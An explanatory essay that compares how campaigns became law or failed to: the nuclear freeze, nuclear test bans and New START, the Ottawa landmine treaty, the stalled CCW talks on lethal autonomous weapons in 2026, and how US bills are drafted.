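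Britain's *Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026. Section 1 makes it an offence to sell tobacco, herbal smoking products or cigarette papers to "a person born on or after 1 January 2009". The offence applies to the seller, not the young smoker, though an adult who buys for someone in the banned group also breaks the law. A seller who took all reasonable steps to avoid the sale has a defence.

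A fixed date is simple to apply because shop staff need only compare it with the customer's date of birth, as the Department of Health and Social Care's *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers* (2026) points out, whereas an ordinary age limit requires them to work out the customer's age. The ban starts on 1 January 2027, the day the oldest people it covers turn 18, so nobody who can already legally buy cigarettes will lose the right to do so.

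## Why did the nuclear freeze never become binding law?

The nuclear freeze was a demand that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s about seven in ten Americans supported it, but it got no further than a non-binding resolution in one house of Congress. Nobody had settled how to tell whether a superpower had frozen its arsenal. The new British tobacco law is easier to apply, because a shopkeeper can compare a customer's date of birth with a cutoff date.

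### From the Call to the ballot

Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, had been giving talks to American peace groups since 1975 and thought they needed one attainable goal. Several already wanted the United States to halt weapons production on its own. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* recounts that Forsberg told them in December 1979 that most Americans would support a halt if it applied to both superpowers. Four months later, she and three peace organisations published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race".

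She argued that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so neither side would lose by stopping. The next generation of missiles would be accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, which would tempt both governments to fire first in a crisis. A freeze would stop both sides from building those missiles, and reductions could follow.

The campaign began before Ronald Reagan won the presidency in November 1980. Forsberg said its purpose was to strengthen people in Washington who already wanted good agreements with Moscow (*Interview with Randall Forsberg*, War and Peace in the Nuclear Age, 1987). She planned to win over peace groups, then larger organisations and the general public, and only then enter elections. Supporters in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot that November anyway, and it won in 59 of 62 towns.

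On 12 June 1982, between half a million and a million people marched through New York to Central Park. Nobody counted them, and the evidence doesn't support a narrower range. *Huge turnout for anti-nuke rally* (Chapman and Kramer, 1982) put the crowd at more than half a million. The Arms Control Association's *The Fight Continues* reports that police estimated over 750,000 by mid-afternoon and that the total later reached a million. Even at the low figure, it was the largest protest the country had seen.

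That autumn nine of the ten states that voted on the freeze approved it, Wisconsin in September and eight others in November. Only Arizona rejected it. Sources disagree about the cities and counties. Jagoda (1982), in *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states*, counted 29 local victories in November, while Wittner gives 34 out of 37. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, a 1985 account of the debate, reports 25 wins on 28 state and local ballots, which looks too low beside Jagoda's newspaper count. The average margin was about 60 to 40, although California passed its measure with only 52.3 per cent.

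The state votes on the freeze created almost no legal obligations. Massachusetts voted on whether a state official should tell the president and Congress that the people wanted a negotiated moratorium, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *1982*. California's measure required the governor to write a letter, and New Jersey's was purely advisory.

### The resolution in Congress

On 10 March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution, and Representatives Edward Markey and Silvio Conte introduced the same text in the House. It called on the United States and the Soviet Union to "decide when and how to achieve a mutual and verifiable freeze" and then negotiate reductions. The sponsors left the start date, the list of weapons and the inspections to the negotiators.

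Reagan rejected the freeze within weeks, saying that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority" that a freeze would make permanent. He backed a rival resolution from Senators John Warner and Henry Jackson that called for a freeze only after both sides had reduced their arsenals to equal levels. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that he had run a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies who toured the country speaking against the freeze. Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped to start the freeze movement. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it.

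The Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected the freeze resolution in June 1982. After heavy White House lobbying, the full House voted it down 204 to 202 in August. Freeze supporters claimed to have gained 20 to 30 House seats in the November elections, and on 4 May 1983 the new House passed a freeze resolution 278 to 149.

By then its opponents had rewritten much of the resolution. Under one amendment, a freeze would lapse unless reductions followed "within a reasonable, specified period of time". *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, a page in Voteview's database of congressional votes, lists other changes. Until both countries had ratified an agreement, nothing in the resolution could prevent the United States from modernising and deploying its weapons. Any freeze had to allow weapons to be replaced one for one with others of the same type, and the talks had to maintain "essential equivalence"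 between the two arsenals.

The debate lasted 42 hours, and Mackay reports in *The nuclear freeze resolution* that much of it concerned whether the text would bind the president's negotiators. The question was reasonable, because a joint resolution becomes law if the president signs it. But this one only listed objectives for talks, and Reagan would not have signed it. The House Republican leader, Bob Michel, compared the resolution to trying to embrace 50 pounds of jello. According to the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan called the amended version "greatly improved" but said he still could not responsibly support it.

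House members could vote for the freeze and still support a missile it would have stopped when money was at stake. On 24 May, 20 days after the freeze vote, the House backed the recommendations of the Scowcroft Commission, a presidential panel that wanted to deploy 100 new MX missiles. In July, members voted 220 to 207 against removing the MX from the defence bill, according to Voteview.

In the Senate, Kennedy attached the freeze to a bill raising the federal debt limit, mainly to put every senator on record before an election year. On 31 October 1983 the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set his amendment aside. A week later it rejected, 50 to 42, a narrower and still non-binding proposal to suspend flight tests of new missiles with several separately aimed warheads.

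In December the campaign finally asked Congress to use its power over spending, by cutting off money for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles, provided that the Soviet Union stopped too. The cutoff would have had legal force, but the movement lost supporters over it because members could no longer endorse the freeze and still vote for the MX missile. Walter Mondale ran on a version of the plan in the 1984 presidential election and lost heavily.

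### What a binding freeze would have needed

The National Academies found no authoritative, detailed statement of the freeze. The closest was Forsberg's November 1982 article in *Scientific American*. Her proposal would have stopped the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons, the assembly of warheads, and the testing, production and deployment of missiles designed to carry them. Countries could have repaired old weapons or replaced them with the same type, but not improved them.

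A treaty would still have had to define "new", because missiles wear out and engineers replace their guidance computers and other parts. Half of the tritium in a thermonuclear warhead, a radioactive gas, decays in about 12 years, so both countries would have needed a reactor to make more while they stopped making other weapons material. Aircraft were harder still, because many could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs. Forsberg proposed allowing only conventional versions, allowing one-for-one replacement, or leaving the aircraft out and controlling their warheads. Her supporters replied to critics that a complete halt needed fewer definitions than a treaty with quotas, since any new missile would be a violation.

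The baseline was also in dispute. A freeze requires a record of what each side has on the starting day, and both governments must find that position tolerable. The Soviet Union had more land-based missiles, while the United States had more warheads and bombers. In Europe, the Soviet Union had about 600 intermediate-range missiles, and the United States had none comparable. Moscow had made the same objection as Reagan in 1964, when it refused a partial freeze proposed by Washington because it would be stuck in second place.

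It was possible to verify compliance with some parts of a freeze. American satellites already watched the large Soviet plants that produced weapons material, and international inspectors had methods for checking civilian reactors. A workshop assembling warheads was much easier to hide. The Reagan administration argued that even very intrusive inspections would give little confidence that warhead assembly had stopped. Freeze supporters answered that a few secret warheads would hardly matter when each side had 20,000 to 30,000. This was a good argument about military risk, but senators who distrusted Moscow wanted proof of compliance.

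A bilateral freeze needed both governments to agree, and the American government did not. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev called for a freeze on strategic weapons in May 1982. In October 1983 the Soviet Union proposed a comprehensive freeze at the United Nations, where 84 countries voted for it and 19, including the United States, voted against. The offer may have been propaganda, as the Reagan administration believed, since it relied on satellites and an existing joint commission for verification, with extra measures only "if necessary". No one tested it in negotiations. Congress could not do so because only the president can negotiate a treaty. Any treaty would then have needed the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

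Better drafting would therefore not have produced a freeze treaty while Reagan was president. It might have produced a narrower spending law, but the campaign did not have the votes even for that.

### Did the campaign change anything?

Wittner makes the strongest case that the freeze movement influenced Reagan. In April 1982, about five weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them. His communications director, David Gergen, recalled that many officials saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". In late 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue" he might propose to the Soviet leader that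 they abolish all nuclear weapons.

These statements show that protest worried the White House and affected how the president talked, but they are weaker evidence of its effect on the treaties that followed. For that, Wittner relies on Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, met leaders of Western peace groups and said his "new thinking" had absorbed their demands. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) makes a similar claim from the campaign's side. Gorbachev had reasons to flatter Western campaigners, but he also unilaterally stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, a step they had long wanted.

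European protest deserves some of the credit that American accounts give to the freeze. According to History News Network, Reagan recalled that his first secretary of state wanted early talks partly because support for disarmament was growing in West Germany and elsewhere. In November 1981, four months before the freeze resolution reached Congress, Reagan proposed that both sides eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. At the Wilson Center, the historian David Patterson and the retired arms negotiator Stan Riveles accepted the broad thesis of Wittner's work but disagreed with him on important points.

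Sceptics credit Reagan's military build-up. In a memoir published by ZNetwork, a former campaigner recalls hearing George Bush say that the Russians could not keep up with it, and that the Cold War would still be going on if the country had listened to the freeze movement. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gives the sceptics some support. The freeze would have left the Soviet missiles in place and blocked the American ones that NATO began deploying in 1983. The treaty, signed four years later, abolished both. But this does not prove that the American missiles made Gorbachev agree, since he also wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West.

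The literature is lopsided. Peterson (2011) observes in *Peace through strength* that historians of Reagan largely play down the political threat from the movement, while former members' memoirs dominate the writing about the freeze. Wittner's statement that the campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s goes too far. The superpowers had stopped testing and cut their arsenals, but the US Navy was still putting new Trident II missiles on submarines, which a freeze would have forbidden. The movement probably helped bring Reagan to the negotiating table but did not determine what he signed.

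### A narrower demand: stop the tests

A ban on nuclear tests covers one activity, and an explosion is harder to hide than a workshop. Scientists also began working on how to detect tests decades before governments agreed on a complete ban.

In the 1950s, radioactive fallout from nuclear tests in the open air alarmed the public. In July and August 1958, experts from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to decide whether compliance with a test ban could be verified. Underground tests were the hardest to verify because they shake the ground much as earthquakes do. The experts proposed a network of some 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships. They thought it could identify most underground explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb, if inspectors could visit the sites of doubtful tremors. Within months, American officials announced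 that new test data showed small explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had believed.

The argument then narrowed to inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. They could not agree, so the treaty they signed that August banned only tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each country could detect from outside the other's territory. Testing continued underground for almost thirty years.

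Seismologists used the time to work on telling nuclear tests from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, while an earthquake is a slip along a fault, so an explosion usually produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake that sends an equally strong signal through the Earth's interior. Stations can also estimate depth, and a tremor many kilometres down cannot be a bomb. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both blocs, to design a worldwide system for sharing seismic data. It ran large trials in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. The group had no power to ban tests, but it gave negotiators a monitoring network that they could write into a treaty.

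The American pause in nuclear testing came through a spending bill. In 1992 Hatfield, who had co-sponsored the freeze ten years earlier, joined Senators James Exon and George Mitchell in adding a clause on testing to the annual bill for energy and water projects. The bill also contained money for a giant particle accelerator in Texas, which President George H. W. Bush wanted. He objected to the clause but signed the bill that October, a month before the presidential election.

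The clause stopped all American tests until 1 July 1993. After that it allowed at most 15, mainly to check the safety of warheads, and it prohibited tests after 30 September 1996 unless another country tested. Unlike the freeze resolution, it named the activity and the dates. It also needed no foreign signature, because the exception let the United States test if others did. The timing was favourable because the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia and France had announced their own pauses. President Bill Clinton extended the American pause and used none of the 15 tests. The last American nuclear explosion was on 23 September 1992.

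### The 1996 treaty and the Senate

Negotiations on a worldwide test ban began in Geneva in January 1994. The resulting Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, so negotiators did not have to agree on a limit. It provides for 321 monitoring stations to detect tremors in the ground, sound in the oceans, and very low-pitched sound and radioactive particles in the air. Members may also request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 countries on the treaty's executive council must approve.

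The Geneva conference worked by consensus, so India was able to block the test ban treaty in August 1996. The treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international doctors' group opposed to nuclear weapons, explains that this was an unusual ending for such talks. Governments that wanted to ban landmines soon left the Geneva conference. The test ban's negotiators, however, had kept the requirement that 44 named countries with nuclear technology all ratify the treaty before it could take effect.

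Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, but the Senate did not vote on it until 13 October 1999. It received 48 votes in favour and 51 against, and needed 67 to pass. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Republicans mainly objected that the ban would hinder modernisation of the American arsenal and that other countries could cheat undetected. The directors of the weapons laboratories had testified that their programme for maintaining warheads without tests was promising but unproven.

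The objection about cheating has since weakened. In 2006 the unfinished monitoring network detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. The network could still miss a tiny explosion, but a country would learn much less from one. Reliable detection did not persuade the Senate, though, and no president has put the treaty to another vote.

### Nuclear limits in December 2026

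The test ban has 188 signatures and 179 ratifications but is still not in force. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed it. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway. North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017.

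In October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had ordered nuclear weapons testing to begin "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary denied that any nuclear explosions were planned, and none had taken place by late September 2026. The UN's disarmament chief warned that resuming tests could set off another arms race (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

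New START, a treaty signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never restarted, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without a joint limit on these weapons for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

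Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing the main limits while the two sides worked on a successor, and Trump declined. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Trump's administration wants a new agreement that includes China, but no negotiations are under way with Russia or China. China has long resisted joining, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones. In August a source told Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

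Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Their declaration repeated Reagan's April 1982 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

The Arms Control Association has responded by calling for a freeze in which the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would stop enlarging their nuclear forces and add no warheads to the missiles and bombers they already have. Satellites can be used to count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone, which New START's inspectors used to count.

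## How did the call to ban landmines become a treaty, and what has happened to the call to ban autonomous weapons?

The campaign against landmines got a treaty in 1997 without Washington or Moscow, whereas the nuclear freeze had depended on both agreeing to it. An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive, usually buried or hidden, that goes off when someone steps on or touches it. Mines can stay live for decades after a war ends, so many of their victims are farmers and children.

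### The campaign and the export moratorium

In October 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They included Handicap International, which fitted victims with artificial limbs, the Mines Advisory Group, which cleared mines, and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, which employed the campaign's coordinator, Jody Williams. The founders demanded an end to the use, production, stockpiling and sale of anti-personnel mines.

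The first American law came the same month. Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont had met a boy in Honduras who had lost a leg to a mine. He amended the annual defence bill to include a one-year moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines, and President George H. W. Bush signed the bill. The moratorium had little effect on the Pentagon, since American forces could keep and use their own mines. It was also easy to enforce, because it covered a specific weapon, activity and period, and officials could refuse export licences. In 1993 the Senate voted 100 to 0 to extend it for three years. More than a dozen governments soon announced export limits of their own, and Belgium banned the mines outright in 1995.

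The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which treats people wounded in wars and promotes the laws of war, supplied much of the evidence. In medical journals, its surgeons described typical injuries, such as the loss of a foot or leg from stepping on a buried mine, and wounds to the hands and face from picking one up. The ICRC estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month. This was a rough projection from patchy records, though few better estimates were available.

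Generals could dismiss a surgeon's opinion about tactics, so the ICRC also commissioned a military study, written by a former British brigadier. *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996) reviewed 26 conflicts since 1940 and found little evidence that these mines had decided any of them. Dozens of officers from many countries endorsed the conclusion.

### Consensus fails and Canada sends an invitation

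Governments first tried to tighten the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which already restricted how armies laid mines. A conference to review the treaty opened in Vienna in September 1995. It worked by consensus, so any government could block a change. The delegates agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers but could not agree on mines.

They agreed on a set of limits in Geneva the following May. Mines had to contain enough metal for a detector to find them. Mines scattered from aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves, and no more than one in a thousand could still work after 120 days. Governments could put off some of these duties for up to nine years. About 40 countries already wanted a complete ban, but the talks required consensus, so the result was a technical code for building and laying mines.

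Canada invited the pro-ban governments to a meeting in Ottawa that October. On the last day of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked them to come back in December 1997 to sign a treaty. He had told the campaign and the ICRC in advance, but few of the governments, and many diplomats were annoyed.

Austrian diplomats circulated a first draft of the treaty in November 1996 and had revised it twice by May 1997, after meetings with other governments and comments from the ICRC and the campaign. Negotiators took the third version to Oslo in September. Only governments that had endorsed the aim of a total ban could take full part, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. Campaigners could attend and speak but not vote. The conference adopted the treaty on 18 September, and 122 governments signed it in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December.

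### What counts as an anti-personnel mine

The treaty defines a mine as a munition designed to be placed under, on or near the ground or another surface and set off by a person or vehicle. This covers home-made mines as well as factory-made ones, but not unexploded shells and cluster bomblets, which are just as dangerous to a farmer. A separate treaty banned cluster munitions in 2008.

The Ottawa treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" and able to injure or kill. Because the definition depends on what sets the mine off, a Claymore, which sprays steel balls in one direction, is legal when a soldier fires it by hand and illegal when a tripwire sets it off. The 1996 rules had said "primarily designed". The ICRC and the campaign objected that a government could claim a mine had some other primary purpose, and the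 Ottawa text dropped "primarily".

The next sentence of the treaty says that an anti-vehicle mine does not become an anti-personnel mine just because it has an anti-handling device. Armies often fit these devices to explode when an enemy tries to remove the mine. The device must be part of the mine, attached to it or placed under it, and must respond to somebody intentionally disturbing the mine. Governments still disagree about anti-vehicle mines so sensitive that a passer-by could set them off. The campaign regards these as banned, while several governments say it depends on the mine's intended target.

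The United States wanted this clause changed at Oslo because some of its weapons scattered anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together. It argued that the anti-personnel mines were anti-handling devices for the anti-tank mines, but they lay nearby and were not attached to them. It also wanted an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay. When the conference did not accept these terms, President Bill Clinton refused to sign the treaty.

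Campaigners had come to Oslo asking for a ban with no exceptions, reservations or loopholes. If the United States kept mines in Korea, other countries with a dangerous border could ask for the same. Self-destructing mines sometimes fail to destroy themselves, so a clearance team has to treat the whole field as live. A total ban was also easier to check, since any new anti-personnel mine would be a violation. The treaty does let armies keep a small number of mines for training.

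### What the treaty did, and who has left

Members must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask to extend the clearance deadline. They have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The treaty created no inspectorate, and the campaign took on much of that job, publishing a yearly country-by-country survey, the Landmine Monitor, since 1999.

The Monitor counted more than 9,000 casualties from mines and other leftover explosives in 1999, and fewer than 3,500 in 2013. Reporting was less complete in the early years, so the real fall was probably larger. Casualties rose again with the wars in Syria, Yemen, Myanmar and Ukraine, and reached 6,279 in 2024. Governments outside the treaty laid some of these mines, and armed groups made many others. The treaty does not explain all of the earlier fall, since several wars ended in those years, but little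 else explains the mine clearance and the destruction of stockpiles.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. Their governments argued that they could not give up a weapon that slows infantry when their most likely attacker uses it freely. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed. Ukraine could not leave, because a country at war remains bound until the fighting ends. In July 2025 it instead declared that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for suspension.

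Because the treaty allowed no exceptions, a government that wanted mines along only one border had to stay out of it altogether.

### Stop Killer Robots

Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013, with help from Jody Williams and other veterans of the landmine campaign. The groups wanted to ban weapons that choose and attack targets without human control, before armies came to depend on them.

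That year Article 36, a British group in the coalition, proposed "meaningful human control" as the test. Few governments would defend a weapon under no human control, so the phrase attracted wide support. But it is much harder to apply than a test of what sets off a mine. Suppose an operator sends a drone to attack any tank it recognises within a certain area over the next two hours, and software chooses which tank to hit and when. Some governments would call this control, while others want a person to approve each attack. But an operator with a few seconds to approve each of several hundred targets would also pass that second test, on paper. American policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate.

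Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the CCW, where the mine talks had failed. In 2023 they told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to agree on elements of an "instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That wording left open whether the result would be legally binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted a text from governments' proposals and revised it over 30 days of formal meetings.

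### The draft text

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a weapon combined with technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the parameters of the target, so the tank-hunting drone would be covered. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair added this point because some governments feared that the word "identify" would narrow the description. Despite the word "lethal", the weapon need not kill anyone to be covered. The draft also allows "certain types of systems" to be excluded later.

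The draft's prohibitions add little to existing law, which already forbids the same conduct with any weapon. The draft forbids using autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war or whose effects soldiers cannot anticipate and limit, and it forbids aiming any autonomous weapon at civilians.

The newer part calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To ensure it, governments should limit the types of target and the area, duration and number of attacks. A person should have to approve any significant change to the mission, and there should be a way to shut the weapon down or make it disable itself. These are real restrictions, but most are worded with "should" and none specifies a number. An army that allowed a drone ten minutes over one trench and an army that allowed a week over a province could both say they had set a limit.

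Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) called for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack human control, whatever term the text used for that control. It also objected that the text no longer required effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable."

The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It used a different phrase, "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer describes "control". According to a United Nations machine transcript, Greece accepted the change because it thought the rest of the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had wanted "human" attached to both words. The transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows that Austria complained the following week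 that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had been removed.

Human Rights Watch still considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). By then, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 countries that supported using the experts' work for that purpose, up from 42 a year earlier.

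### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Seven of them, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, proposed opening negotiations on new rules. Campaigners counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the campaign's worldwide count as 130 countries in favour and about a dozen against. The 98 comes from monitoring the conference itself, where a country's position on opening talks had immediate consequences.

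*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal's wording changed over the week. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its main terms had alternatives beside them, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone could explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but his account of the outcome matches the news agencies' reports.

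At about two on Saturday morning, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was no longer in the text.

The experts now have until 2028 to work out an instrument by consensus, and governments will decide afterwards whether it binds them. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a significant step forward and said the consensus rule had kept it from going further. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations.

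### The case against a ban

Lex International named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia told the September meeting in Geneva that the laws of war already apply in full to weapons that use AI, that it saw no convincing reason for preventive restrictions, and that each country should choose its own methods of human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. In 2018 the United States similarly told the Geneva talks that better sensors and software could help soldiers avoid hitting civilians. In November 2026 it favoured voluntary norms.

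The argument about accuracy is plausible for some weapons, such as missile defence systems that protect the people below by firing faster than a person can react. But that is more a reason to exempt such systems than to have no rules. Edwards reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit only weapons that target people and those whose workings or effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

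Everyone agrees that existing law applies, but the claim that it is enough is harder to settle. According to ThePrint, In den Bosch told Reuters that some governments see a gap in accountability because the law places duties on states and people, not machines. If a drone picks the wrong target through a software error that nobody foresaw, prosecutors may find no one who intended or knowingly risked the attack, though a state can still owe compensation. General law also covered landmines before 1997, because it forbade indiscriminate attacks, but it did not stop armies from leaving them in fields.

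Opponents of a treaty rarely stress military advantage in the Geneva talks, but it is probably their main reason. The war in Ukraine gave armies a strong reason to want drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts the link to their pilot. A government that gave these up would also have to trust its rivals to do the same, and compliance is hard to verify because a software update could make a piloted drone autonomous.

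### Why the landmine campaign had it easier

Landmines were easier to ban partly because they are easier to define than autonomous weapons. A mine has one function, and an engineer can usually tell from the fuse whether a person would set it off. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and the same drone may operate autonomously one day and not the next. Still, governments have agreed on a working description of autonomous weapons, so the difficulty of defining them was not the only thing that stopped the talks in November.

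Landmine victims were also easy to see. Amputees spoke at conferences, and Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a minefield in Angola in January 1997. She died the day before the Oslo conference opened, when the world's press was already interested in her cause. Victims of autonomous weapons are harder to identify. Activists cited by ABC News say that armies have used drones that attack independently in a few places but not yet widely, and a survivor can seldom know whether a person or a program chose the target. Still, a ban can pass without visible victims. States agreed by consensus to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely, and the great powers accepted the ban because they did not much want the weapon.

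That makes military value more important than the weapon's definition or its victims. Canada, Austria and Norway could give up mines without losing much militarily, and the ICRC's study helped persuade other armies. The withdrawals since 2025 support this explanation. Five governments had come to think they might need mines, although neither the definition of a mine nor the injuries it causes had changed.

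Treaty supporters could now take the talks outside the CCW, as Canada did with landmines. Løvold concludes that they will have to, while Russia says that moving the talks would be counterproductive. They could also use the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. It has also started treaty talks over the objections of powerful members, including the talks on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed country has joined.

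A treaty among willing governments might do less against autonomous weapons than the Ottawa treaty did against mines. Much of the good from the Ottawa treaty came in countries such as Mozambique and Cambodia, which joined it and had mines in their own soil to clear. Autonomous weapons leave nothing comparable to clear, and the countries doing most to develop them would be outside the treaty.

The Ottawa treaty also influenced countries that refused to sign it. The United States kept its export moratorium for decades and almost stopped using anti-personnel mines. Campaigners could embarrass governments because anyone could photograph a mine in the ground, but the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person chose its last target.

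## Who writes the text of a law?

At the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, a Dutch diplomat drafted the text and governments argued over single verbs. Members of the US Congress rarely work so closely on the wording. Sitaraman (2015), who saw the work firsthand as a senior counsel to Senator Elizabeth Warren, reports in *The Origins of Legislation* that staff write virtually everything, while members set the direction and vote, sometimes after reading only a short summary by party staff.

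### From a memo to a statute

A campaign group that wants a federal law usually starts by sending a memo, sometimes with a draft bill attached, to an aide who covers several subjects for one member of Congress or to the staff of the committee that handles the issue. The group cannot go directly to Congress's professional drafters. Each chamber has its own drafting office, and the House Office of the Legislative Counsel works only for members and committees, according to its *Welcome to the Office of the Legislative Counsel*.

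If the member likes the idea, staff send the drafters an outline or a rough bill. The drafters are nonpartisan lawyers who keep each request confidential. They settle the definitions and cross-references and work out which existing laws the bill must amend. According to Cross and Gluck (2023), the two offices write the text of most federal legislation. No House rule requires members to use them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* (2014). The House office then had about 50 lawyers. In 2023 and 2024 it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three for each of the 10,564 that members introduced, according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. About one in twenty introduced bills becomes law.

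After a bill is introduced, a committee may hold a mark-up, a meeting where members propose and vote on amendments. If the House and Senate pass different versions, a conference of members from both chambers can negotiate a single text, as happened with the 1970 Clean Air Act. Staff can also settle the differences before either chamber votes.

Congressional staff wrote the text of a 2013 law on pharmacies that mix their own drugs. Senators had tried to tighten the rules in 2007 but failed after heavy lobbying by the industry. In 2012, contaminated drugs from one company caused a meningitis outbreak that killed at least 32 people. The following spring, Republican and Democratic staff on the Senate health committee met with experts and interested groups, agreed on a draft, and posted it online for comment before any senator introduced it. The committee passed the bill, but it then stalled.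 The staff negotiated a revised version with their House counterparts, which became law in November.

Sitaraman counts eleven such routes to a first draft, and several start outside Congress. In February 2009 President Barack Obama and Representative Barney Frank agreed that the administration would write the first version of the Dodd-Frank Act on banking. The Food and Drug Administration negotiates with drug companies over the fees they pay it, and the government then sends the text to Congress. The bank Citigroup reportedly wrote a 2013 bill on financial derivatives.

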